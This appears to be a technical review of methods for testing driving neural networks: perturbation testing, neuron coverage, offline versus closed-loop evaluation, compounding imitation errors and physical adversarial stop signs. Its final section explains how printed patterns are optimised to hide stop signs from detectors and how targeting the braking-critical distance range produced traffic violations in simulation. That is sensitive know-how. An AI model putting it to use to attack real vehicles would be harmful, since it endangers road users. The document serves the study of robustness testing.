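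A disagreement also proves an error only where there is one right answer. If two networks steer round an obstacle on opposite sides, both may be right. If all the networks make the same mistake, DeepXplore misses it. Pei and colleagues consider this unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. However, their own three driving networks shared a basic design and a training set, which makes shared mistakes quite plausible. The search also takes longer when the networks are similar. For two handwritten-digit networks whose training sets differed by 10,000 images out of 60,000, DeepXplore needed 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. With a difference of 100 images it needed 616, and with a difference of one image it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

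### DeepTest: the same road in fog and rain

Tian and colleagues applied nine kinds of changes to recorded frames: brightness, contrast, blur, fog, rain, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation. They also searched for combinations by applying two random changes to a frame, keeping the result if it activated new neurons, and trying the successful changes first later on. Starting from 100 frames, the search raised the neuron coverage of one network's image-processing part from 46% to 88%.

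The tested networks were Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in Udacity's competition. Epoch uses single frames, while Rambo uses the differences between three consecutive frames and Chauffeur uses features from the previous 100. But all these frames still come from the recording.

The strictest metamorphic relation would require exactly the same angle before and after the perturbation. That would flag many harmless differences, so the researchers relaxed it:

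$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human driver's angle for frame $i$ and $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the perturbed frame. $\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the unmodified frames. An output counts as wrong if its squared error is more than $\lambda$ times $\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$. Because the rule compares the network's output with the driver's angle rather than with its angle for the unmodified frame, it needs a recording of a human driver, which a purely metamorphic test would not.

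In an invented example, the driver steered 0.10 on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees, or 2.5 degrees to the left. The network returns 0.15 for the original frame, which is fine, but $-0.30$ for the same frame with rain, or 7.5 degrees to the right. The second output differs from the driver's angle by 0.40, which gives a squared error of 0.16. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, so with $\lambda = 2$ the limit is 0.12 and the output counts as an error. With $\lambda = 3$ the limit is 0.18 and the output passes, although the network steers right where the driver steered left.

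Epoch's mean squared error was 0.10, so its limit at $\lambda = 2$ is 0.20, and the same output also passes. The rule therefore allows a less accurate network to make larger mistakes, which is hard to justify in a safety test.

The choice of $\lambda$ has an enormous effect on the number of errors. The table gives the counts across all three networks, with the tolerance for Chauffeur converted to degrees. (The conversion takes the published error figures at face value.)

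| $\lambda$ | Largest error allowed for Chauffeur | Single simple perturbations | Fog | Rain | Combinations from the search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 2 | 8.7° | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 | 16,957 |
| 3 | 10.6° | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

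Tian and colleagues use $\lambda = 5$ and report 6,339 erroneous behaviours. Of these, 4,112 come from Rambo in fog, so the total mostly reflects one network's weakness, repeated over many frames. The researchers checked the reported errors by eye and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms. A tolerance of nearly 14 degrees should produce few false alarms. They did not check for dangerous outputs that the rule failed to flag.

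The column for simple perturbations depends on a second threshold. The researchers counted errors only for perturbation settings at which the network's mean squared error stayed within 0.03 of its value on unmodified frames. They wanted to exclude changes such as a 30-degree rotation, after which the correct steering angle is hard to determine. But the filter also discards any perturbation that the network handles badly on most frames, so if a strong blur ruined nearly every output, its errors would not be counted.

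Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch with foggy and rainy images. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. It also fell slightly on unmodified frames. The test images had the same artificial effects as the new training images, so the improvement may not carry over to real weather. They acknowledge that their fog and rain may not be exactly reproducible in reality.

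### Does neuron coverage help to find faults?

Both tools use neuron coverage to guide the search, assuming that activating more neurons exposes more faults. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure. The original papers already contain reasons to doubt that it is.

Pei and colleagues ran their search on handwritten digits three times with the coverage term and three times without it. The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and lowered the number of disagreements every time, in one case from 871 to 776. They reasonably argue that the raw number is a poor measure, because tiny variations on one failing image can inflate it without revealing a new fault. They also argue that coverage makes the tests more diverse, and their diversity score rose in all three comparisons. But that score is the average pixel distance between a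 generated image and its starting image. It rises whenever the images change more, even if they all change in the same way, so it doesn't show that the search found more kinds of fault.

The evidence for coverage-guided testing from steering networks is also thin. Tian and colleagues cited the rank correlation between neuron coverage and steering angle as support. The correlation was 0.78 for Epoch but $-0.10$ for Chauffeur and $-0.11$ for Rambo. Even a strong correlation with steering angle wouldn't show that coverage correlates with errors.

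Testing can also reach nearly full coverage before it finds all the faults. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100% coverage, and reports that more corner-case behaviour was found after that. Coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold, as the contrast with the 3.9% above shows. One of Rambo's three parts reached 97% on 100 unmodified frames, so a coverage-guided search had almost no coverage left to gain.

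Researchers have tried to repair the measure with a 2023 criterion called NLC, which uses no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that this value can fall as a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and $-10$, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and $-5$ reduce it to 62.5.

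The NLC paper suggested ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. A tester who starts with 5 and $-5$ ends at 62.5, and one who starts with 10 and $-10$ ends at 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order changed the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. The older threshold measures avoid these problems but record only whether a neuron's output crossed the threshold.

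Kim and colleagues accept that NLC may still be useful for guiding a test generator. They also describe a measure that covers combinations of input features instead of neurons, and they say it correlates strongly with fault detection. Work on the guided approach continues with *FuzzInsight* (October 2026), which is about the trade-off between efficiency and effectiveness in coverage-guided generators. Still, the evidence here suggests that high neuron coverage is a poor indicator of whether a steering network is robust.

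### Invalid images and changed answers

A generated image is a useful test only if it still belongs to the task and the tester's assumed answer is still correct. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) checked both conditions for five generators, using 220 human judges. An image counted as valid if people could confidently assign it one of the task's labels. All the tests were on classifiers, and every starting image was either a digit 5 or a pizza.

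DeepXplore, adapted to test one network at a time, did reasonably well. People judged 81% of its handwritten digits valid, 77% of its photographed house numbers and 90% of its everyday photographs. Among the valid images, 92%, 79% and 94% respectively had kept their original label. So for house numbers, a tester could not rely on about two in five of the supposed errors.

Two of the generators, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, used generative models, which learn from the training images to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The test generator varies those numbers, or the model's early layers, instead of individual pixels. The pictures can look convincing and still be bad tests, because the change may also alter the correct label. People accepted 90% of Sinvad's house numbers as valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit, a 5. In one case, people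 read the altered 5 as a 1. If the network also classifies that image as a 1, the test wrongly records a failure. On everyday photographs, all of the Feature Perturbations images were judged valid and kept their original label, but there were only 20 of them.

Automatic checks help only partly. Riccio and Tonella tested two that flag images unlike the training data, and these agreed with people 78% of the time. On everyday photographs, both checks accepted every image, including some from Sinvad that people could not recognise as anything.

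For a steering network, the corresponding condition is that the correct steering angle has not changed. A scene can fail this condition even when it is easy to recognise. If a tester shifts a frame 50 pixels sideways, the car appears to be in a different part of the lane, and a good driver might steer back towards the centre. A network that does the same is behaving correctly. Tian and colleagues show a 50-pixel shift as one of their false alarms.

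Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 types of perturbation from earlier research and kept 32. Rotation and shearing, both of which DeepTest used, were among the six they rejected, because these can distort a frame so much that even a person couldn't choose a valid driving command. To set the maximum strength of the others, they increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, then went back one level. This is still a judgement by eye, and it is a more direct test of whether a person can understand the scene than of whether the correct steering angle has stayed the same.

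Both types of generative perturbation on their list also failed the check. *DeepRoad* (2018) had already used generative models in metamorphic tests of steering networks, but seven years later Lambertenghi and colleagues still found such images unsuitable for general use. A model that converts frames from one visual domain to another works only on frames like those it learned from, and style transfer exaggerates textures and colours. Closed-loop platforms such as the one in *Driving in Corner Case* have since begun to use generated images. This makes tests more varied, but a realistic image can still have a different correct answer, as the house numbers did.

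### From a wrong angle to a lane departure

Pei and colleagues write of self-driving cars crashing into guard rails, but their test used only still images. A network output a left turn for one picture and a right turn for a slightly darker copy. Lambertenghi and colleagues place DeepXplore, DeepTest and the later DeepBillboard among the offline methods that other researchers have found inadequate for revealing system-level failures.

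As with the made-up robot earlier, one large error can matter less than a small one that repeats. Suppose a car has its axles 2.8 m apart, drives at 10 m/s and processes 20 frames per second. An error of 15 degrees on one frame exceeds Chauffeur's limit at $\lambda = 5$. Even if the wheels responded at once, the error would move the car only about a centimetre sideways and turn it by less than 3 degrees before the next frame, and the steering limits that von Stein and colleagues describe would reduce both. An error of 5 degrees passes at every value of $\lambda$ in the table, but if it repeated for one second on a straight road, the car would end up about 1.6 m off course, far enough to cross the line of an ordinary lane.

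## The same steering networks tested in a closed loop

A tester can check how often a wrong steering angle coincides with a lane departure by running a network on saved images of a road and then letting it drive the same road. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues did this in a simulator in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), using Autumn and Chauffeur, two networks from the Udacity competition. Ul Haq and colleagues extended the study in 2021 with a third network, Komanda, and more scenarios. In this section, robustness means the robustness of the whole car.

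### Average angle error against distance from the lane centre

The extended study used PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. A scenario sets 32 attributes, such as the shape of the road, the weather and the car's speed. There are more than $2^{32}$ combinations, so the researchers chose 90 scenarios that together contain every pair of attribute values.

For the offline test, the simulator drove the car itself and saved the camera images, each with a steering angle computed from the road's shape. The network then predicted an angle for every image, and the researchers averaged the errors:

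$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i|$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the simulator's angle for image $i$ and $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the network's. An average error of 2.5 degrees or more counted as a failure. In the online test, the network steered the car, and a run failed if the car was ever about 1 m or more from the centre of its lane.

The comparison depends heavily on the offline limit of 2.5 degrees. The researchers asked what steering error would put a car 1 m off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. The car covers 22.5 m in that time, and a straight path at 2.5 degrees to the road would take it 1 m off centre. But a car with its wheels turned follows a curve. With 2.7 m between the axles, a constant, uncorrected error of about 0.6 degrees at the front wheels would be enough. The offline limit therefore looks too lenient, which would make offline testing miss more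 failures. However, Ul Haq and colleagues note that halving the limit still leaves many disagreements.

| Network | Both tests passed | Only the online test failed | Only the offline test failed | Both tests failed | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |

The car failed in 224 of the 270 online runs, and the offline test had passed 150 of those failures, about two thirds. The rank correlation between average angle error and distance from the lane centre was below 0.5 for every network. In the 2019 study, the offline and online tests disagreed in 44% of the 50 scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and every disagreement was a failure that the offline test missed.

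The link from offline failure to online failure looks much stronger. The offline test flagged 76 runs in the extended study, and 74 of them also failed online. Ul Haq and colleagues write that large offline errors "always" led to severe safety violations. The two exceptions were close to both the offline and online limits, and the researchers found that the car stayed within the online limit only because the road was short. Still, 83% of all runs failed online, so flagging 76 runs at random would have caught about 63 failures. Later experiments with a small radio-controlled car, described below, also cast doubt on this one-way link.

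Simulation took up to 20 or 30 minutes per scenario, so it would help to know when the faster offline test is enough. The researchers ran more than 700 scenarios, about 350 hours of simulation, and used a rule-learning program to look for conditions under which offline and online results agree. The best rule was for Chauffeur on straight roads with pavement alongside, and it was right 71% of the time. Disagreement was easier to predict, with Autumn's two results differing in about 95% of cases on curved roads. The researchers concluded that offline results can't be used to reduce online testing.

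The paper attributes the missed failures to small errors that accumulate. In one of its scenarios, the network's error was below 1 degree on every saved image, yet the car went more than 1.5 m off centre when the network drove. This explanation is plausible, but the saved images came from the simulator's own well-centred drive. The network may have made much larger errors on the images it received as the car drifted away, and the offline test did not measure those errors.

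### The last three seconds before a failure

*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) raises this objection and another about the averaging. Suppose a run has 200 images, and the network is wrong by 0.5 degrees on the first 180 and by 10 degrees on the last 20, just before the car leaves the road. The average error is 1.45 degrees, so the run passes the offline test.

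They repeated the 2019 comparison on a Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car with a camera, and on a simulated copy of it. The physical track was 11 m long and 52 cm wide. They retrained Autumn and Chauffeur separately for the physical and the simulated car, using recordings of a human driver that included the driver steering back from near the edge of the track. To cause failures, they corrupted the camera images during the drive in 18 ways, such as adding noise, blur or fog.

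For each failed run, the researchers looked only at the 63 images from the three seconds before the car left the road. These images had no correct steering angles because the network was driving. For each image, they found the most similar-looking one in the training recordings of the same part of the track and used the human driver's angle from it. The limit on the average error remained at 2.5 degrees.

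With 18 failing and 18 failure-free cases per network, the angle errors and the driving results agreed in 94% of cases for the simulated Autumn and in all cases for the simulated Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83% of cases for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur. (One row of the published counts shows two missed failures for the physical Chauffeur, but the text and the column totals show none.) When Stocco and colleagues went back to averaging over whole simulated runs, the offline test missed far more failures. Their table shows that it missed 11 of 18 for Autumn and 9 for Chauffeur, but the percentages in their text imply 18 and 8.

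The large errors did occur in the images just before the failure, which weakens the claim that small errors alone explain the missed failures. This is much weaker evidence that offline testing can substitute for online testing, because images recorded from a good driver don't include the last three seconds before a failure. A tester can only get those images by letting the network drive until it fails.

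The comparison was also easy. Every failing case had corrupted images, while every failure-free case had clean ones, apparently taken from a single lap per network. A test that only detected corruption would have scored just as well. The comparison included no runs in which the car stayed on the road despite corrupted images, which would have been a harder check.

On the physical car, nine of the 36 failure-free cases had an average error over the limit. Stocco and colleagues examined the four of these that came from Autumn and found differences in driving style. In one bend the human steered about 10 degrees to the right while the network steered fully right, at 16 degrees, and both made it through. Elsewhere the network began a left turn a few images before the human did. Ul Haq and colleagues had hardly ever seen such large offline errors without a failure.

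The two studies also differ on whether simulated images can replace real ones. Ul Haq and colleagues paired real and simulated drives by their steering angles and found that average errors differed by less than 2.5 degrees in over 95% of pairs for Autumn and Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur. Stocco and colleagues reanalysed 31 of these pairs and found a large statistical difference between Autumn's errors on real and simulated images in 30 of them. When they instead used a generative model to convert real images into simulated-looking ones, none of the differences was large. The simulator is probably good enough for this purpose if the simulated images match the real ones, which they often didn't in the original pairs.

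### Why the largest error can be the harmless one

A made-up lane-keeping car makes the mechanism easier to follow. It drives at $v = 10$ m/s, has a wheelbase of $L = 2.7$ m, and processes 15 images a second. If $y$ is its distance from the lane centre in metres and $\psi$ its heading relative to the road in radians, then:

$$\dot{y} = v \sin\psi, \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

The dots stand for rates of change. A steering angle $\delta$ changes the heading, and the heading changes the position. For each image the network outputs

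$$\delta = -0.05\,y - 0.735\,\psi + e$$

where $e$ is the error that a perturbation adds. Without an error, the rule steers the car back towards the centre without swinging past it. The edge of the lane leaves the car a margin of 0.8 m.

Suppose a perturbation causes an error of 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees) on one image. Before the next image arrives, the car turns by about 0.05 radians (3 degrees). The next image shows the car pointing slightly away from the road's direction, and the network starts to steer back. The car moves about 0.13 m off centre, and after four seconds it is back within a centimetre of the centre.

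Now suppose every image has an error of only 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees. The network's correction grows with the car's offset $y$ and cancels the error when $0.05\,y = 0.05$, so the car drifts towards an offset of 1.0 m. It crosses the 0.8 m margin after about 2.2 seconds, or 33 images.

| Error over 100 images | Largest error | Average size of error | Farthest from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
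| 0.2 rad on one image | 0.2 rad | 0.002 rad | 0.13 m |
| 0.05 rad on every image, always the same way | 0.05 rad | 0.05 rad | 1.0 m |
| 0.05 rad on every image, alternating left and right | 0.05 rad | 0.05 rad | Under 0.02 m |

Ranking these by the largest error on a single image again puts a harmless case first. The MAE correctly ranks the constant error above the one-image error, but it can't separate the constant error from the alternating one because it discards direction, which matters as much as size. A limit on the MAE wouldn't reliably catch the constant error either. A constant error of 2.4 degrees would pass the 2.5-degree limit from the studies above, but the car would still settle about 0.84 m off centre, outside the margin.

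This also explains how two networks with the same offline score can drive differently. Stocco and colleagues cite experiments by Codevilla and colleagues (2018) that found such pairs in the CARLA simulator.

### When the car reaches positions the network never learned

The made-up car can steer back from anywhere in the lane, but a trained network may lack examples from far off centre. Suppose the driver in its training recordings never strayed more than 0.3 m from the centre. The constant error takes the car past that distance in 0.8 seconds, and after that the network's own errors may add to those caused by the perturbation.

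The quadratic limit on this kind of damage, mentioned earlier, comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross and colleagues restate it as follows:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps when the network chooses the actions, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the same expected cost when the expert chooses them. Each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step outside the lane. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. The bound holds however the car and the road behave.

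The square comes from counting the steps a mistake can spoil. A mistake at step $t$ can affect that step and all the later ones, $T - t + 1$ in total. If each step brings a chance $\epsilon$ of a first mistake and the robot never recovers, the expected extra cost is at most

$$\epsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this gives 5.05, about half the bound of 10.

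Ross and colleagues give the formula for a case where growth like this really occurs. A program predicts a sequence in which each output depends on the one before, so one mistake makes all the following outputs wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With the same figures, the program makes 0.1 mistakes on average in an open-loop test, where someone supplies the correct previous output each time. In a closed-loop test, where it uses its own previous output, it makes about 4.7, or about 47 times as many.

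Feedback keeps the growth linear under the two conditions mentioned earlier, quick recovery by the expert and a low error rate in the network's own situations. For that case, Ross and colleagues prove this bound:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the network's own situations, and $u$ is the largest number of extra bad steps that one wrong action can lead to if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If $u$ is three, a run of 100 steps has at most 0.3 extra bad steps on average. If the expert can't recover, for instance because the car has gone over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps in the run, and the number of extra bad steps can again grow quadratically with the length of the run.

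Ordinary training on an expert's recordings measures the network's error rate only in situations the expert reached. Ross and colleagues proposed the DAgger algorithm to address this. The network drives, the expert labels each situation the network reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the network trains again on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the training data include the positions that the network's mistakes lead to. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

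DAgger doesn't help if recovery is impossible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert for advice during training. A lane-keeping car can usually recover until it hits something, so the worst case is probably too pessimistic for small deviations.

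### Steering angles are continuous

This analysis is hard to apply directly to steering because the error rate counts every action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. If a driver steers 2.00 degrees and the network steers 2.01, that counts as a mistake, although the difference is harmless. A network that always does this has an error rate of 1, which makes the quadratic bound true but useless, since the bound for 100 steps is 10,000 and the highest possible cost is 100.

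Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure the size of the error instead, and find that it can grow exponentially rather than quadratically. They construct systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both with the expert in control and with no control. Even in these systems, a network that responds smoothly and without randomness, and has learned only from the expert's recordings, can have an error when running that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

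The proof uses two systems, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell them apart. Each system has its own expert, whose steering would make the other system unstable. Sending no commands would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. A network that imitates one expert may be steering the other system, where small errors grow. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned controller tested.

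The researchers built this worst case on purpose, and it differs from a car, which doesn't return to its lane by itself if it points slightly off the road's direction with its wheels straight. For systems like a car, Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain imitation works with only limited compounding of errors if the expert's control is smooth and stabilises the system, and the recordings are spread widely enough over possible situations. This supports including recoveries from the lane edge in the training data, as Stocco and colleagues did for the Donkey Car.

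Another remedy is action chunking, in which the network outputs several actions at once and the robot carries them out before looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies it together with more varied training data. The drawback in perturbation tests is that one perturbed image determines several commands, so the robot can't use the next image to correct the mistake as quickly.

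Two robots with the same network can also differ in robustness because their lower-level controllers, which turn the network's commands into motor movements, can amplify its errors differently. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the controller's settings change this amplification.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested trained robot controllers by introducing an error in one situation at a time and tracking what followed. The error clearly died away in few situations. Where the researchers could determine its rate of change, the error often grew, though the growth levelled off over longer periods. They conclude that robots need explicit training to recover from deviations, because ordinary imitation learning doesn't reliably produce this ability. An offline test on a careful driver's recordings can't show whether a network has this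 ability, because the driver seldom needs to recover.

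## A stop sign seen from an approaching car

To hide a stop sign from an approaching car, a pattern printed on the sign has to mislead the car's neural network at many sizes and angles. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any pattern could do this. Even if one can, the car may still stop, because it combines detections from many images and only has to recognise the sign in time to brake. In this section, robustness refers to the whole car.

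### The dispute about viewing distance

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that the perturbations of the time posed little danger to cars. They printed perturbed stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and ran YOLO on the photographs. YOLO is an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. From 0.5 m, it found 29% of the signs with a multi-step perturbation and 65% of the unmodified ones. From 1.5 m, it found 27% of the perturbed signs and 28% of the unmodified ones, so the perturbation had almost no effect at that distance.

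The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook a perturbed sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They suggested that a majority vote over recent frames would correct such mistakes.

This was weak evidence for the confident claim in the paper's title. At 1.5 m, YOLO missed most of the unmodified signs too, so the perturbation had few detections to prevent. Distance didn't always weaken the perturbations either. With one that the researchers had generated against a classifier, YOLO's detection rate relative to unmodified signs fell from 70% at 0.5 m to 23% at 1.5 m, probably because the pattern was coarser and still visible from further away.

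Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by including the changes of view in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the perturbed object $x'$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y' \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original object and $y'$ is the wrong label the tester wants. Each $t$ is a transformation, such as a change of distance, angle or lighting, and $T$ is the distribution it comes from. The function $d$ measures how different the original and altered objects look to the camera, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that difference. The negative log-probability is a loss, so the search minimises the expected loss over all the views rather than the loss in a single view. In practice it samples some views at each step and averages their gradients.

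Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.98 from close up and 0.02 from far away. The average of the two logarithms is $-1.97$. Another pattern gives 0.6 from both distances, for an average of $-0.51$. The search ranks the second pattern higher, although the first is almost certain to work at close range.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a perturbed surface and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. An image classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of the photographs and "turtle" in two. A wider range of views generally required a larger perturbation. The method fixes $T$, the distribution of transformations such as changes in viewpoint, in advance, so it does not cover perturbations that a tester updates as the car moves.

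The turtle showed only that a pattern can keep fooling a classifier when the view changes. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues argued that detectors are harder to fool. Another group's printed stop signs had misled classifiers that were given pictures cropped closely around the sign. Cropping and resizing make the sign fill the picture the same way every time, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes seldom fit exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies. Two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, recognised the other group's signs about as well as ordinary ones.

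Two months later, three of the four researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. It describes a construction that fooled both detectors but needed large perturbations, and reports that the construction also works on physical objects. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) described posters and stickers that make a detector ignore a stop sign. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN with patterns that a person would probably notice but not be fooled by. These results settled the question for detectors, but none showed that a car would fail to stop.

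### A success rate of 71.2% and no violations

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five combinations of three published attacks and four detectors, using full-size printed stop signs. They filmed each sign from the driving lane of a real road, at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. They divided the approach into nine distance bands and calculated how often the detector found the sign in each.

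A simulated car then drove towards a simulated stop sign. The simulator supplied the correct detection, and the researchers deleted it at random at the miss rate they had measured for that distance. The rest of the car's software consisted of a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system, and standard controllers for speed and steering.

The attack success rate here is the share of images in which the detector missed the perturbed sign. It was 71.2% for the RP2 attack on YOLOv2, between 41% and 54% for three other combinations of attack and detector, and 5.2% for the one combination that used Faster R-CNN. Wang and colleagues ran each combination ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, and report that the car never crossed the stop line.

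The 71.2% is an average over the nine bands shown in the table. The last two columns are for a different attack, FTE, on the newer YOLOv5.

| Distance | YOLOv2, clean sign | YOLOv2, perturbed | YOLOv5, clean sign | YOLOv5, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
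| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

YOLOv2 never detected even the clean sign beyond 20 m. Counted the same way, a clean sign has an "attack success rate" of 66.4%, so the perturbation added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the perturbed sign slightly more often than the clean one. The perturbation had a substantial effect only in the last 10 m, and mostly in the last metre, when the car should almost have stopped.

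Wang and colleagues' results are inconsistent on whether the car always stopped for a clean sign. Their first table shows no violations with clean signs at any speed. A later table includes only cases where the car always stopped for a clean sign, and it omits YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. The later table is more plausible, since a car at 35 mph needs about 20 m to stop and YOLOv2 can't detect a clean sign from that far away.

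### Tracking and braking distance

A tracker starts a track, its record of an object, only after the detector has found the object in several images in a row. It deletes the track only after several misses in a row. Between detections, it estimates the object's position from earlier ones. Wang and colleagues tried settings that start a track after three or four detections and delete it after five, six or 40 misses.

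A car travelling at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 6 m/s², the hardest braking in the study, this is about 10 m at 25 mph, 15 m at 30 mph and 20 m at 35 mph. To stop in time, the car must have a track of the sign before it gets that close. Missed detections after that point make little difference.

One attack on YOLOv3, called SIB, had an average success rate of 53.1%, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of images at 15 to 20 m. At 30 mph, that is the last band before the car has to brake. If the images were independent, the chance of missing the sign in five consecutive images would be

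$$0.096^5 \approx 0.000008$$

or about 8 in a million. Losing an existing track is therefore very unlikely. Starting one is less certain. With 20 images a second, the car records about seven in that band, and the chance of four consecutive detections among them is about 86%. Detections from further away raise it somewhat. Ten runs without a violation fit this, but they would also fit a true violation rate of up to about 26%, the 95% upper limit for zero failures in ten.

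Misses are probably not independent, because consecutive images show the sign at almost the same size and in the same light. Whatever causes a miss in one image, such as glare, is likely to be present in the next. If a miss made the next miss 80% likely, the chance of five in a row would be $0.096 \times 0.8^4$, or about 4%, which is nearly 5,000 times higher than if misses were independent. The simulation deleted detections independently, so it could not reproduce such streaks. Assuming independence can also exaggerate the effect of an attack. A detector that finds the sign in only a few images may find it in consecutive ones and start a track, which is very unlikely if the detections are scattered at random.

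The result also depends on hard braking. The original FTE attack caused no violations with hard braking, but with gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², it caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. At that rate, a car needs about 36 m to stop from 35 mph, and YOLOv5 almost never found the perturbed sign from beyond 30 m. There are no clean-sign results for gentler braking to compare with these, though. YOLOv5 found the clean sign in only about half the images at 30 to 35 m, so the car might sometimes have run that sign too.

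### Searching where the car can still stop

One of the two limitations Wang and colleagues found in how the earlier attacks sampled views is that every apparent size of the sign got equal weight. A sign's size in pixels, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed spends time at each size in proportion to $1/s^2$. For signs from 30 to 416 pixels across, about 75% of an approaching camera's images show the sign at under 100 pixels, but equal weighting puts only about 18% of the samples in that range.

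The earlier searches also used a range of sizes that didn't account for the car's braking distance or the maximum distance at which its detector can detect the sign. Between those two distances, which Wang and colleagues call the system-critical range, a missed detection can affect whether the car stops. In this range, the attack that averaged 71.2% succeeded in only 33.1% of images.

Their method, SysAdv, corrects both the weighting and the range, and can be added to existing attacks. Across three combinations of attack and detector, it raised the average success rate in the critical range from 31% to 69%. The violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 70%, but varied widely across the six cases.

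| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The attack reached 10% only after a further change, without which it caused no violations. At 25 mph the car can brake later, when the sign appears larger and is harder to hide.

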